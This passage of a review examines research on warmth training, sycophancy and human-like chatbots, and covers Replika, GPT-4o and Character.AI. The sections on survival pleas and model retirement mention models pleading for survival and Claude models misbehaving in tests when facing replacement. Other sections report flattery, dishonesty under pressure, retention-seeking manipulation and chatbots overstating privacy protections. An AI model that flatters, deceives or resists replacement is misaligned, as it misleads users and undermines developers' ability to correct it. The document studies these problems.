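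### The reply from Shi and colleagues

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that separating the effect of warmth from that of fine-tuning requires a neutral baseline, a model trained on the same data with no change of tone. They prepared 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, about ten times as many as in the Nature study. They trained one set of models on ChatGPT's original replies and another on warm rewrites produced with the Nature study's instructions for warmth. All the models were small, with 8 billion parameters.

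The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed after training on the original replies and after training on the warm ones. The first three tests also appear in the Nature study.

| Test | Llama: original / warm | Qwen: original / warm | DeepSeek: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Misconceptions | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Medical exam | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
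| School mathematics | −14 / +2 | +1 / −3 | −27 / −23 |

On the three shared tests, models trained on the original replies lost an average of 6.3 points, and those trained on the warm replies lost 5.9. The loss from the original replies is almost as large as the Nature study's 7.43 points. If that study had compared its warm models only with untrained ones, this result would have undermined its conclusion.

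Shi and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The training conversations are mostly long and varied, while the tests consist of single questions that need a fact or a calculation, so adapting to the conversations may make a model worse at the tests. To check this, they built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, mostly from the same sources as the tests or similar ones. Training for warmth on these examples did very little harm, and no model lost more than 3 points on trivia, misconceptions or medical exam questions.

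That result supports the mismatch explanation but does not prove it. Practice on medical exam questions could raise a model's medical score enough to hide a loss from warmth, and this second experiment had no version with an unchanged tone to reveal such a loss. Another possible explanation is that a newer model learns to give worse answers by imitating the original replies, which came from versions of ChatGPT available by 2023.

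### Why the two studies disagree

Neither study's control isolates the effect of warmth. The Nature study compares warm rewrites with cold rewrites, so any difference could come from the harm of warmth or the benefit of directness. Shi and colleagues compare warm rewrites with the original replies. The rewriting model may also have tidied up or corrected the answers as it made them warmer, which would make warm training look less harmful than it is. A fair comparison needs replies that the same model has rewritten in a neutral tone, and neither study included any.

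Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily. They used about five times as many conversations, counting repeats, and changed the models in steps twice as large as the Nature study did for its open models. Heavier training does more unintended damage to a model's abilities, which could hide a modest effect of tone. Small models may be especially easy to damage. The only model both teams trained was Llama-8b, which was also the one that lost general knowledge in the Nature study, and Ibrahim and colleagues never ran the cold control on it. The reply may well be right about Llama-8b, but it is much weaker evidence about Llama-70b or GPT-4o, for which the Nature study does have a control.

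The difference in scoring is probably the most important. In the Nature study, models wrote free answers, as a chatbot would. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for misconceptions and the medical exam, and on trivia they counted an answer as correct only if it matched an accepted one. Multiple choice measures whether a model can pick out the truth, but a warm model might do this and still fail to tell a worried user the truth plainly. The Nature study's results suggest this, because its warm models kept their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge but got worse in open conversation.

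The reply also has no good test of whether models agree with users' false beliefs. Its sycophancy questions ask for opinions on philosophy, politics and research, and often have no correct answer. The three small models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time before any training, which left almost no room for warmth training to increase that rate.

### What warm instructions do without training

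Shi and colleagues' experiments with instructions support their argument less. They gave Llama-8b and GPT-4o-mini increasingly warm instructions without fine-tuning them, so a mismatch in training data cannot explain the results. Llama-8b scored 55% on the medical exam when told to be direct and unemotional, 56% when told to be friendly, and 43% when told to behave like the user's closest friend. Under that last instruction, its score also fell from 74% to 58% on misconceptions and from 43% to 22% on a separate set of medical reasoning questions.

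Under the warmest instructions, GPT-4o-mini lost only 2 points on the medical exam and 1 on misconceptions. It lost 11 on trivia, though some of that loss may come from chatty answers that did not match the accepted wording. The same instructions helped Llama-8b in mathematics, where its score rose from 39% to 65%. Shi and colleagues suspect that the long, detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning.

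The pattern suggests that ordinary friendliness reduces accuracy only slightly, but that trying to sound like a devoted friend can make a weak model much less accurate. However, the models given unemotional instructions were also told to focus on accuracy, which gave them an advantage unrelated to tone.

The same paper gives little support to the finding about sadness. Shi and colleagues tested the models from their second experiment on 1,664 questions with added emotional sentences. On trivia, the warm version of Llama lost 5 points of accuracy and the untrained version lost 4. On medical reasoning, the warm version fell only from 53% to 49%, while the untrained version fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred upset users to crisis services instead of answering them. These averages combine sadness with anger, happiness and desperation, so they don't directly contradict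 the Nature study, but they suggest that its result for sad users may depend on the models and the wording.

### What survives

The clearest sign of harm from warm replies concerns honesty. Shi and colleagues used a test called MASK, which finds out what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else, for example by asking for an article claiming that the moon landings were faked. A model scores well if it sticks to true beliefs. In the experiment with 4,803 examples, they compared warm training with training in which the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm for mistaken users, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

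| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After task-matched training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen (8 billion parameters) | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (8 billion parameters) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

In all three models, training for warmth lowered honesty, and training to match the tone to the task gave better results than warmth did. The warm and tone-matched versions learned from the same questions, and GPT-4o wrote the replies for both, so this comparison is fairer than the one with unrewritten replies. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's unqualified statement that warmth is not the root cause.

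The test has only 125 questions, so differences under about 12 points could easily be due to chance, including Qwen's fall and the advantage of task-matched training for DeepSeek. Task-matched training still left two of the three models less honest than they were at the start. The firm replies may also have taught models to disagree with people as well as to sound firm, in which case the improvement came partly from content. The harm to honesty also depends on the training data, since in the larger experiment with old ChatGPT conversations, warm training gave all three models higher honesty scores than training on the original replies did.

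Shi and colleagues also found a result consistent with the Nature study when they trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward for empathy. Its replies to counselling questions became more empathetic, but its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. A single run of one model is weak evidence on its own, but this method is closer to how companies train chatbots than either team's main experiment.

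The evidence suggests that training a model to be warm with everyone, whatever they ask, can make it less accurate and less honest. The risk seems greatest for small models and in free conversation. This is a narrower claim than the Nature study's headline range suggests, and it remains uncertain how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth. The two teams trained only models from 2024 or 2025, so current models may not lose the same amount of accuracy.

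### An experiment that would settle it

The two teams could resolve most of this together. They would take one set of conversations and have one model write a neutral, a warm and a cold version of every reply. People who did not know the study's purpose would check that all three contained the same facts. The teams would keep the original replies as a fourth version. They would then train several models of different sizes on each version, using both the smaller and the larger amount of data, and repeat each run a few times.

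Every model would answer the same questions in free text and in multiple choice, with and without a sad remark or a false belief from the user. If warmth causes the errors, the warm models should make more of them than the neutral ones in free text, and the gap should grow when the user is sad. If the errors come from a mismatch between the training material and the tests, the warm and neutral models should get worse by the same amount, and both should recover when they train on material that resembles the tests. The cold models' results would show how much directness helps.

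The test would also need more questions. With 500 questions and an error rate of around 30%, the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a real effect of 4 points could go unnoticed. The standard error would fall to about 0.9 points with 5,000 questions.

### Why users may reward agreement

Even if developers can make a model warm and accurate, they may not find it rewarding to do so. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans on what happens when an AI takes the user's side. (Myra Cheng, the first author, also led the HumT study.)

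In the first two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had approved of the writer's behavior. Each participant read one reply that either did or did not take the writer's side. In the third experiment, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. The table shows the effect of a flattering AI compared with a critical one, on seven-point scales.

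| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict meant actions such as apologising or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering AI more and were 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions.

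In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a friendly, human-like style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or whether they would make amends, but the chatbot's agreement with them did. A chatbot that always agrees would therefore cause this harm even if it were cold, and a warm one would avoid it by disagreeing when it should. Warmth is a danger here mainly if training for it also makes models agree with users more.

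The size of the effects is hard to interpret because the experiments had no neutral condition. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describes how the critical AI in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", even though the researchers had deliberately chosen ambiguous conflicts. Some participants may have been right to feel that they had done nothing wrong. The critical AI could also have pushed people towards apologising as much as the affirming AI pushed them away from it, and people may have liked the affirming AI mostly because the alternative was so harsh. Still, a small majority also preferred the affirming chatbot in the earlier experiment that offered a neutral one.

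### Measuring flattery when there is no right answer

Most advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so researchers need another way to tell when a model agrees too much. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, define *social sycophancy* as protecting a user's self-image too much, either by affirming it or by avoiding anything that might challenge it. For most of their measures, they subtract the share of human replies that do this from the share of model replies that do. On general requests for advice, for example, models validated the user's feelings or views in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, which gives a score of 50 percentage points.

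That baseline is debatable. Much of the human advice came from Reddit, where people are often blunt, and telling someone that their feelings are understandable is not a mistake just because Reddit users seldom do it. Another of the benchmark's measures avoids this problem. The researchers took 1,591 disputes in which the forum had cleared the writer, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other person's side. On average, the 11 models tested told both people that they were not in the wrong in 48% of disputes. A retelling can make a wrongdoer more sympathetic, so clearing both people may be reasonable in a few disputes, but 48% is far too many for that to explain.

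*ELEPHANT* also suggests how training could produce this behaviour. In 1,445 pairs of replies to requests for advice, the preferred reply validated the user 38% of the time and the rejected reply 33%. The pairs came from PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, three of the collections in which preferred replies sounded slightly less human. Raters may dislike a chatty opening but still enjoy hearing that their feelings make sense. The difference is small, and better advice may contain more validation anyway, but preference training can amplify a small, consistent difference.

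### When flattery stops seeming warm

Users tend to rate flattering AI replies lower than mildly supportive ones. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, asked about 1,000 people to rate AI replies about conflicts at work or in private life. The replies were critical, neutral, mildly supportive, strongly approving or gushing. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell once the approval became strong. Perceived warmth usually peaked at mild support and then fell too.

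This is compatible with the preference for flattery in the three experiments, because those compared approval with outright disapproval, and Yu and Rau also found that people rated critical replies poorly. Together, the studies suggest that users will reward a company for moving its model from criticism to gentle agreement, but penalise it for making the model much more agreeable than that, as OpenAI probably did with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

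People also react differently to different kinds of sycophancy. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and excitement about the conversation. In the two samples that used the final scale, each with just under 300 people, people who rated a chatbot as more obsequious trusted it less and were less inclined to use it. Excitement had the opposite association. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust, but people who saw more of it also rated the chatbot as more empathetic (correlation 0.34 in both samples).

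These correlations come from people reading somebody else's conversation, and flattery is easier to spot when it is aimed at another person. They still indicate that uncritical agreement is likely to last longer than grovelling. Users notice grovelling and dislike it, which gives companies a reason to remove it, but they may mistake uncritical agreement for understanding and so not complain about it.

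The one exception Yu and Rau found to the fall in warmth was in personal conflicts about relationships, where the gushing replies seemed warmer than the merely approving ones. They also tested ten models released by 2026 and found more sycophancy in personal conflicts than in work ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic overall, and GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most. The ten models rated their own replies as well as one another's, so the exact ranking is less certain than the difference between personal and work conflicts. Someone who has quarrelled with a partner is therefore more likely to get flattery from a chatbot than someone annoyed with a colleague, and less likely to be put off by it.

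## What happens when a human-like system is changed, sold or withdrawn

Developers sometimes discover a fault in a model only after millions of people have started using it, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic update of April 2025. They then need to be able to retrain the model, change its instructions or withdraw it. This is harder when users are attached to the model, because they may cancel their subscriptions or protest in public, and some may be badly hurt. Even a conscientious developer therefore has a reason to hesitate.

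A model's flaw can also be the reason users are attached to it. If a model flatters people, those who enjoy the flattery most will miss it most when the developer removes it, and they will complain. People whom the flattery misled may never realize it, so the developer will hear much less from them.

OpenAI reversed the April update within days, before users could get used to it. A system that people have talked to for months or years is harder to change.

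### Replika removes erotic role-play

In February 2023 Replika's chatbots stopped taking part in erotic role-play. Users who considered themselves in a relationship with their Replika found that it now changed the subject when they flirted. The company had not warned them, although it had advertised the feature and sold romantic relationships as part of a subscription costing about $70 a year.

Early that month, Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Kuyda told Reuters that neither this order nor pressure from investors had prompted the change. She said she wanted to set safety and ethical standards for the app.

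Moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. One subscriber, who thought of his Replika as his wife, told Reuters that it had become "a shell of her former self". *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas et al., 2024) examines the reaction using online posts and follow-up experiments. Many users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, and those who felt this most strongly were the most likely to mourn and to think less of the new version. In the paper's survey, users said they felt closer to their Replika than to their best friend.

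People who post on a forum are probably more attached than most users, so the study cannot show how common such grief was. But it suggests why a modest correction can hurt as much as a withdrawal. The app still worked, and the company had kept each companion's name and appearance, but some users experienced the change in behaviour as losing someone.

In late March, about seven weeks after the change, Kuyda restored erotic role-play, but only for users who had joined before 1 February. She wrote that the only way to make up for their loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

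### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o twice

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some of these customers had become attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing style. Altman admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on for work had been a mistake. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users only, and he promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

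The protests also affected GPT-5. About a week after its release, OpenAI said it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal. The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users just 15 days' notice. It explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new one, and because they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026). It said that this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

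The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity, because most users could not choose it. If one user in 20 paid for ChatGPT, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with the option. Fortune (2026) estimated that about 100,000 people used GPT-4o, assuming 100 million daily ChatGPT users. But OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users a few months earlier, so the daily total was probably well above 100 million, which would make the number of GPT-4o users higher too.

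Some of them were distraught. One user wrote on X about being told "I love you" by a chatbot: "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it." Fortune reports that users blamed the newer models' guardrails, which OpenAI had added partly to discourage the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. So they were objecting to a safety measure as well as to the loss of a product. OpenAI still retired the model but promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses".

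According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o, so anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1 soon had to move again. OpenAI said GPT-4o would remain available through the API, the interface that programmers use to build a model into their own software, but few people who missed GPT-4o as a friend would have known how to use it.

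### Character.AI's users and their chats

When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, it warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that without a suitable bid "the platform will be wound down". Its users risked losing all their characters. A smaller companion app, Soulmate, had closed in 2023. Jaime Banks surveyed 58 Soulmate users and found that some experienced the closure as a death and some tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

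The auction in December made closure less likely. If the court approves the sale, the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, will get the brand, the app, the AI models, and adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. Character.ai says that "this transaction is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", because the chats are moving so that people can keep using the app (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*). This is reasonable, since a companion without its chat history would no longer seem familiar to the user. But users can keep their companions only if their private conversations go to a company they did not choose.

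Users had reason to expect that Character.AI would not sell their data. Its privacy policy told them, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the states cited this line to the court. The US Justice Department, in a court filing described by Smalley (2026) in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, quoted a chatbot that called itself "a safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without permission. The department found the policy "ambiguous" about whether the company could sell chats, so a user who asked a character about privacy could get a more reassuring answer than the policy supported. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes a similar promise from a chatbot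 posing as a therapist, and argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company obtained the data used to build its models.

State attorneys general began setting out conditions two days after the bankruptcy filing. There were nine, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, describes four of them:

- effective age checks
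- removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to
- advertising opt-outs that apply to a user's whole account

The draft sale contract that Character.ai filed on 5 November included none of the attorneys general's nine conditions on user data (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). Smirks and Pangs's first offer depended on a court order allowing the transfer of chats without users' further consent, and Character.ai's privacy promises would have ended when the sale closed (Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer would not have had to honour requests to delete data either (Oregon Department of Justice (2026), *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*).

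By late November the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) describes what the coalition asked the court to do. The table compares the states' main requests with the situation on 5 December.

| Request | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Independent review of users' privacy | Granted: an ombudsman will advise the court |
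| Reject Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder | Refused: the judge approved it on 24 November |
| Keep children's conversations out of the sale | Under-18 accounts excluded, according to the company |
| Keep other sensitive information out | Adults' chats still included |

The company has not explained why it excluded under-18s, but the most likely reason is the states' objection that state law bars the sale of chats users wrote as minors. About 2.1 million of the 21 million US accounts in the earlier proposal belonged to registered minors. The proposal also covered users' locations and the company's internal risk scores, according to *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (Bradbury, 2026).

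The exclusion has gaps. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 has an adult account, and the states suspect that many children's records are in such accounts. Someone who joined at 16 and is now 19 may also have an adult account containing chats they wrote as a child. The states' argument covers those chats, but the company's announcement mentions only the accounts of under-18 users. The minors whom the exclusion does protect will presumably lose their characters, unless the company makes some other arrangement.

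The court had not approved the sale by 5 December. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) had scheduled the hearing for 3 and 4 December, but the company now expects it on 7 and 8 December and hopes to complete the sale around the end of the month. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform. The ombudsman, data privacy expert Lucy Thompson, advises the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy (Nguyen, 2026, in *Keeping Kids Safe*). The judge could still add conditions to the order.

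A sale can also undo safety decisions. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s was voluntary, and the states worry that a new owner could reverse it (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). Smirks and Pangs says it will maintain the app's safety standards, but a condition in the court's order would be much harder to abandon than that assurance.

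### Dependence or a fair complaint

Some critics attribute the protests to manufactured dependence. They argue that a company trains a model to be irresistibly agreeable, some users come to need it, and their distress then stops the company from correcting it. The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the first part of this account, but preference training can create dependence without the plan that "manufactured" implies.

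Others see these users as customers with an ordinary complaint. Replika's subscribers had paid for something that the company took away without warning, and many of GPT-4o's defenders had built their work around it. Huiqian Lai (2026) studied 1,482 social media posts from the "#Keep4o" campaign and found both practical reliance and emotional attachment. Lai also found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about users' rights.

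OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* explains that organisations can switch some older models back on for a limited time while they adapt. It is hard to see why someone who talks to a model every night deserves less time than a firm that has to rewrite its software.

A long, well-explained transition would help show which of the two readings is right. If users mainly wanted notice, it should satisfy most of them. Dependent users would still be distressed, and might struggle to cope months later. None of the three companies provided a good test, because Replika gave no warning, OpenAI gave 15 days the second time, and Character.AI's users did not know for seven weeks whether the app would survive.

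Grief over a changed or withdrawn system doesn't by itself show that a user was dependent on it, because people also mourn a pub that closes or a series that ends, and few would call them dependent. Some users are probably dependent, others have probably just lost something they valued, and for some both are true. A dependent user can still have a fair claim to advance notice, and arguably a stronger one, since a sudden loss could do that person more harm.

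Accepting this claim need not weaken oversight much if it gives users time to prepare but no veto. A developer could promise three months' notice before routine retirements, let people export their chats, and reserve the right to act immediately when a model is causing serious harm. Users would know the terms before they became attached. The hard cases would be models like GPT-4o, whose faults were real but, in OpenAI's view, not serious enough to justify immediate withdrawal.

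### Models that users think are conscious

Notice of a model's retirement would not satisfy someone who believes that retirement kills it. In August 2025 the Guardian reported on the United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman had set up with a ChatGPT character called Maya. The group does not claim that all AI is conscious, but according to Maya's replies to the newspaper, one of its goals was to protect AIs from "deletion, denial and forced obedience". Taken literally, that would rule out retiring a model or training it to accept correction. The group was a tiny example of the kind of campaign Suleyman feared.

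Such users are probably a minority even among the protesters. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most people still did not believe that AI was conscious after a month with a relationship-seeking model. A model's plea for its own survival is not good evidence of consciousness either, because an agreeable model asked whether it deserves to live may give the answer its user hopes for. If the user then posts that answer in a campaign, the model's sycophancy has helped to keep it in service, though nobody intended this.

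A model's possible interests do not entitle it to stay on sale. A developer can withdraw a model and still keep its *weights*, the numbers set by training, so that someone could run it again later. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but it did not promise to act on them.

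Anthropic gave several reasons for making retirement less final. Some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study old ones, and models might have morally relevant interests. Anthropic also hoped to reduce a safety risk, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users.

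OpenAI has made looser promises. When GPT-4 left ChatGPT in April 2025, Altman wrote that the company would keep its weights "on a special hard drive" for historians. This was more a friendly farewell than a policy, and OpenAI's announcement about GPT-4o doesn't mention storing that model's weights.

Preserving a model costs little and leaves the developer free to withdraw it if it is unsafe, but doesn't help users who want to keep talking to it. A promise to preserve models for as long as the company exists also depends on the company's survival, and Character.AI's models are now among the assets passing to a buyer.

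### Has pressure from users changed a safety decision?

Replika is the clearest case. Kuyda partly reversed a restriction she had presented as a safety measure, and gave users' loss as the reason. Lost subscriptions may also have influenced the decision. The restriction stayed in place for new users, who had no relationship to lose, so existing users seem to have been exempted because of their attachment.

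User protests led OpenAI to reverse its August 2025 withdrawal of GPT-4o, but it is unclear whether the withdrawal was about safety, since OpenAI had not presented it that way. The reversal kept GPT-4o in service for six more months, although the model had a record of sycophancy. The Raine family's lawsuit blamed it for their son's death. When OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to a newer model in September 2025, users protested again, and this time the company defended the change.

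The protests may have had a more lasting effect on GPT-4o's successors. OpenAI says the people who missed GPT-4o influenced the personality of later models, which hundreds of millions of others use. Safety need not have suffered if those models became warmer without becoming more sycophantic. But the evidence on warmth and honesty is a reason to check, and a company's assurance that its internal tests found no problem is weaker than a published result.

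Character.AI is a counterexample. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that its ban on minors' open-ended chats was among the changes the company called "extraordinary steps for our company". Many of the minors were presumably attached to their characters, but lawsuits and regulators put more pressure on the company than the minors could. Attached users seem to have the most influence when they pay and nobody with legal power opposes what they want.

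The lawsuits against OpenAI could produce better evidence. If the company's internal messages from August 2025 become public, they may show whether anyone there argued on safety grounds against bringing GPT-4o back.

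## What designers and lawmakers have tried

Correcting a model is hardest once people are attached to it, so most remedies try to limit attachment from the start. Designers have changed how models talk and for how long, and lawmakers now require some of the same changes. Researchers have tested few of these remedies for their effect on the outcomes that worry people most, such as emotional dependence.

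### Training a model to sound less human

Cheng and colleagues acted on the critics' view by developing DumT, a method that uses their HumT measure of human-like tone to make a model sound less human. They found that replies with a more human-like tone also tended to sound as if they came from someone close to the reader (correlation 0.87). Other researchers have linked that impression of closeness to overreliance and dependence.

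They took conversations from PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, removed duplicates and unsafe material, and set aside a tenth for testing. From the rest they drew 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply was also the less human-like one. They then trained a small Llama model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a form of preference training that needs no separate scoring model. For a preferred reply *s* and a rejected reply *r*, it reduces this quantity:

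loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P_new(s) ÷ P_old(s)) − log(P_new(r) ÷ P_old(r)) ] )

P_old and P_new are the probabilities the model assigns to a reply before and after training, σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β sets how close the new model must stay to the old one. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable and the rejected one less so. Since the rejected reply always sounded more human, the model learned to avoid that tone along with whatever else people had disliked.

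On 3,565 test prompts, DumT sounded less human than both the original model and a control model trained on 500 preference pairs chosen without regard to tone. Cheng and colleagues report that performance did not suffer on RewardBench, which tests whether a model ranks the better of two answers higher. DumT beat the original model on reasoning, safety and difficult conversations, but did worse on ordinary chat. The control model did about as well overall, so the improvement probably came from preference training in general.

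RewardBench is also a poor test of this method. In one of its mathematics sets, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones, so a model that learns to avoid "I" can score well without being any better at mathematics. The ordinary chat questions have the opposite bias, because the answers marked as better tend to be more human-like. It is plausible that DumT lowers performance only slightly, but RewardBench cannot establish this because its scores depend partly on tone.

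Human raters had no clear overall preference between DumT and the original model. DumT did best on prompts from PRISM, where raters preferred it 44% to 35%, and the result on UltraFeedback was almost even. Raters saw only prompts where the two models differed noticeably in tone, about 30% of the test set, so users might not notice the change on most prompts.

Nobody has yet tested whether people who talk to a DumT model for a month become less attached to it. They may not, because HumT measures only tone, and a model could drop phrases like "happy to help" but still ask about the user's divorce every evening.

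A less drastic remedy is to match the AI's tone to the task, which both defenders and critics of human-like AI could accept. Shi and colleagues found that this harmed honesty less than training for warmth did. But it offers no protection in emotional conversations, where the fitting tone is a warm one and people seem most likely to come to rely on AI.

### Reminding users that they are talking to a machine

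Reminders try to correct the user's beliefs without changing how the chatbot behaves. They rest on the argument about deception. If people are harmed because they forget they are talking to an AI, telling them should help. There is some evidence that people do forget. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, using a relationship-seeking model for a month slightly raised people's belief that AI is conscious. A well-timed reminder might also help a young child or someone developing a delusion about a chatbot.

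Most attached users, however, already know that the character they talk to isn't real. According to the New York Times's 2024 account of the death that led to Megan Garcia's lawsuit, a line above the boy's chats reminded him that everything the characters said was made up, and he knew that the character he loved was not real. His case shows that someone can know this and still be in danger, though one case can't show that reminders never work.

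A persuasion experiment also suggests that disclosing AI authorship may not reduce a message's influence. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans a message arguing for a policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly everyone believed the label they saw, yet the labels made no significant difference to how far the message changed their minds. The result may not apply to AI companions, since each participant saw a single policy message from a stranger.

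In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that telling isolated people that their only source of support is not human could make them feel more alone. They infer this from related research and call for studies of when reminders help and when they hurt. Researchers could fairly easily run one by randomly assigning users of companion chatbots to see a reminder at the start, every hour, or never, and tracking their loneliness and dependence for several months.

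The wording of a reminder probably matters too. Freire and colleagues want people to describe AI systems in terms of specific capacities, which suggests a more useful reminder than "I am an AI". An app could tell the user that the company stores the conversation, or that nobody will come to help unless the user calls someone. Those facts are relevant to what the user does next, and even a user who knows the companion is a program may have overlooked them.

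### Limits on time

The case for a session limit depends on whether long use does harm, not on what users believe. The evidence for that harm is mixed. People in the trial by Kirk and colleagues became attached with five to ten minutes of use a day, which an hourly limit would not affect. Such a limit would mainly affect the heaviest users.

The argument for limiting the length of single conversations is better. A forced break would interrupt the build-up of agreement that seems to feed delusions in long chats, provided the chatbot can't draw on the old conversation in the next one. A limit on session length makes more sense when combined with a limit on memory.

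Video games offer a discouraging precedent for time limits on chatbots. In 2019 China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online play on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick et al., 2023) examined billions of hours of playing records and found no credible sign that heavy play became less common. The data did not separate children from adults, so the study could have missed a fall among children alone. Still, anyone proposing time limits for chatbots should explain why children would find them harder to evade.

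### Tests for human-like behaviour

Several research teams have built tests that score models on human-like or clinging behaviour. The tests don't change how a model behaves, but they let developers notice problems before release. OpenAI failed to catch its model's sycophancy before a release in April 2025.

DarkBench (Kran and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test models for six kinds of manipulative design, including sycophancy, human-like claims and "user retention", which means trying to build a friendship with the user. One Llama model showed retention behaviour in 97% of its replies to the relevant prompts. INTIMA, a test that Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite published at Hugging Face in 2025, checks whether a model encourages companionship or maintains boundaries when a user confides in it. All four models tested encouraged companionship more often than they maintained boundaries.

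In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in LLMs* (2025), Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues looked for 14 human-like behaviours in conversations of several turns, with a model playing the user. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after the opening exchange, so tests that use single prompts can miss them. The researchers' study of 1,101 people supported using scores from the evaluation to predict how human-like a system seems to users.

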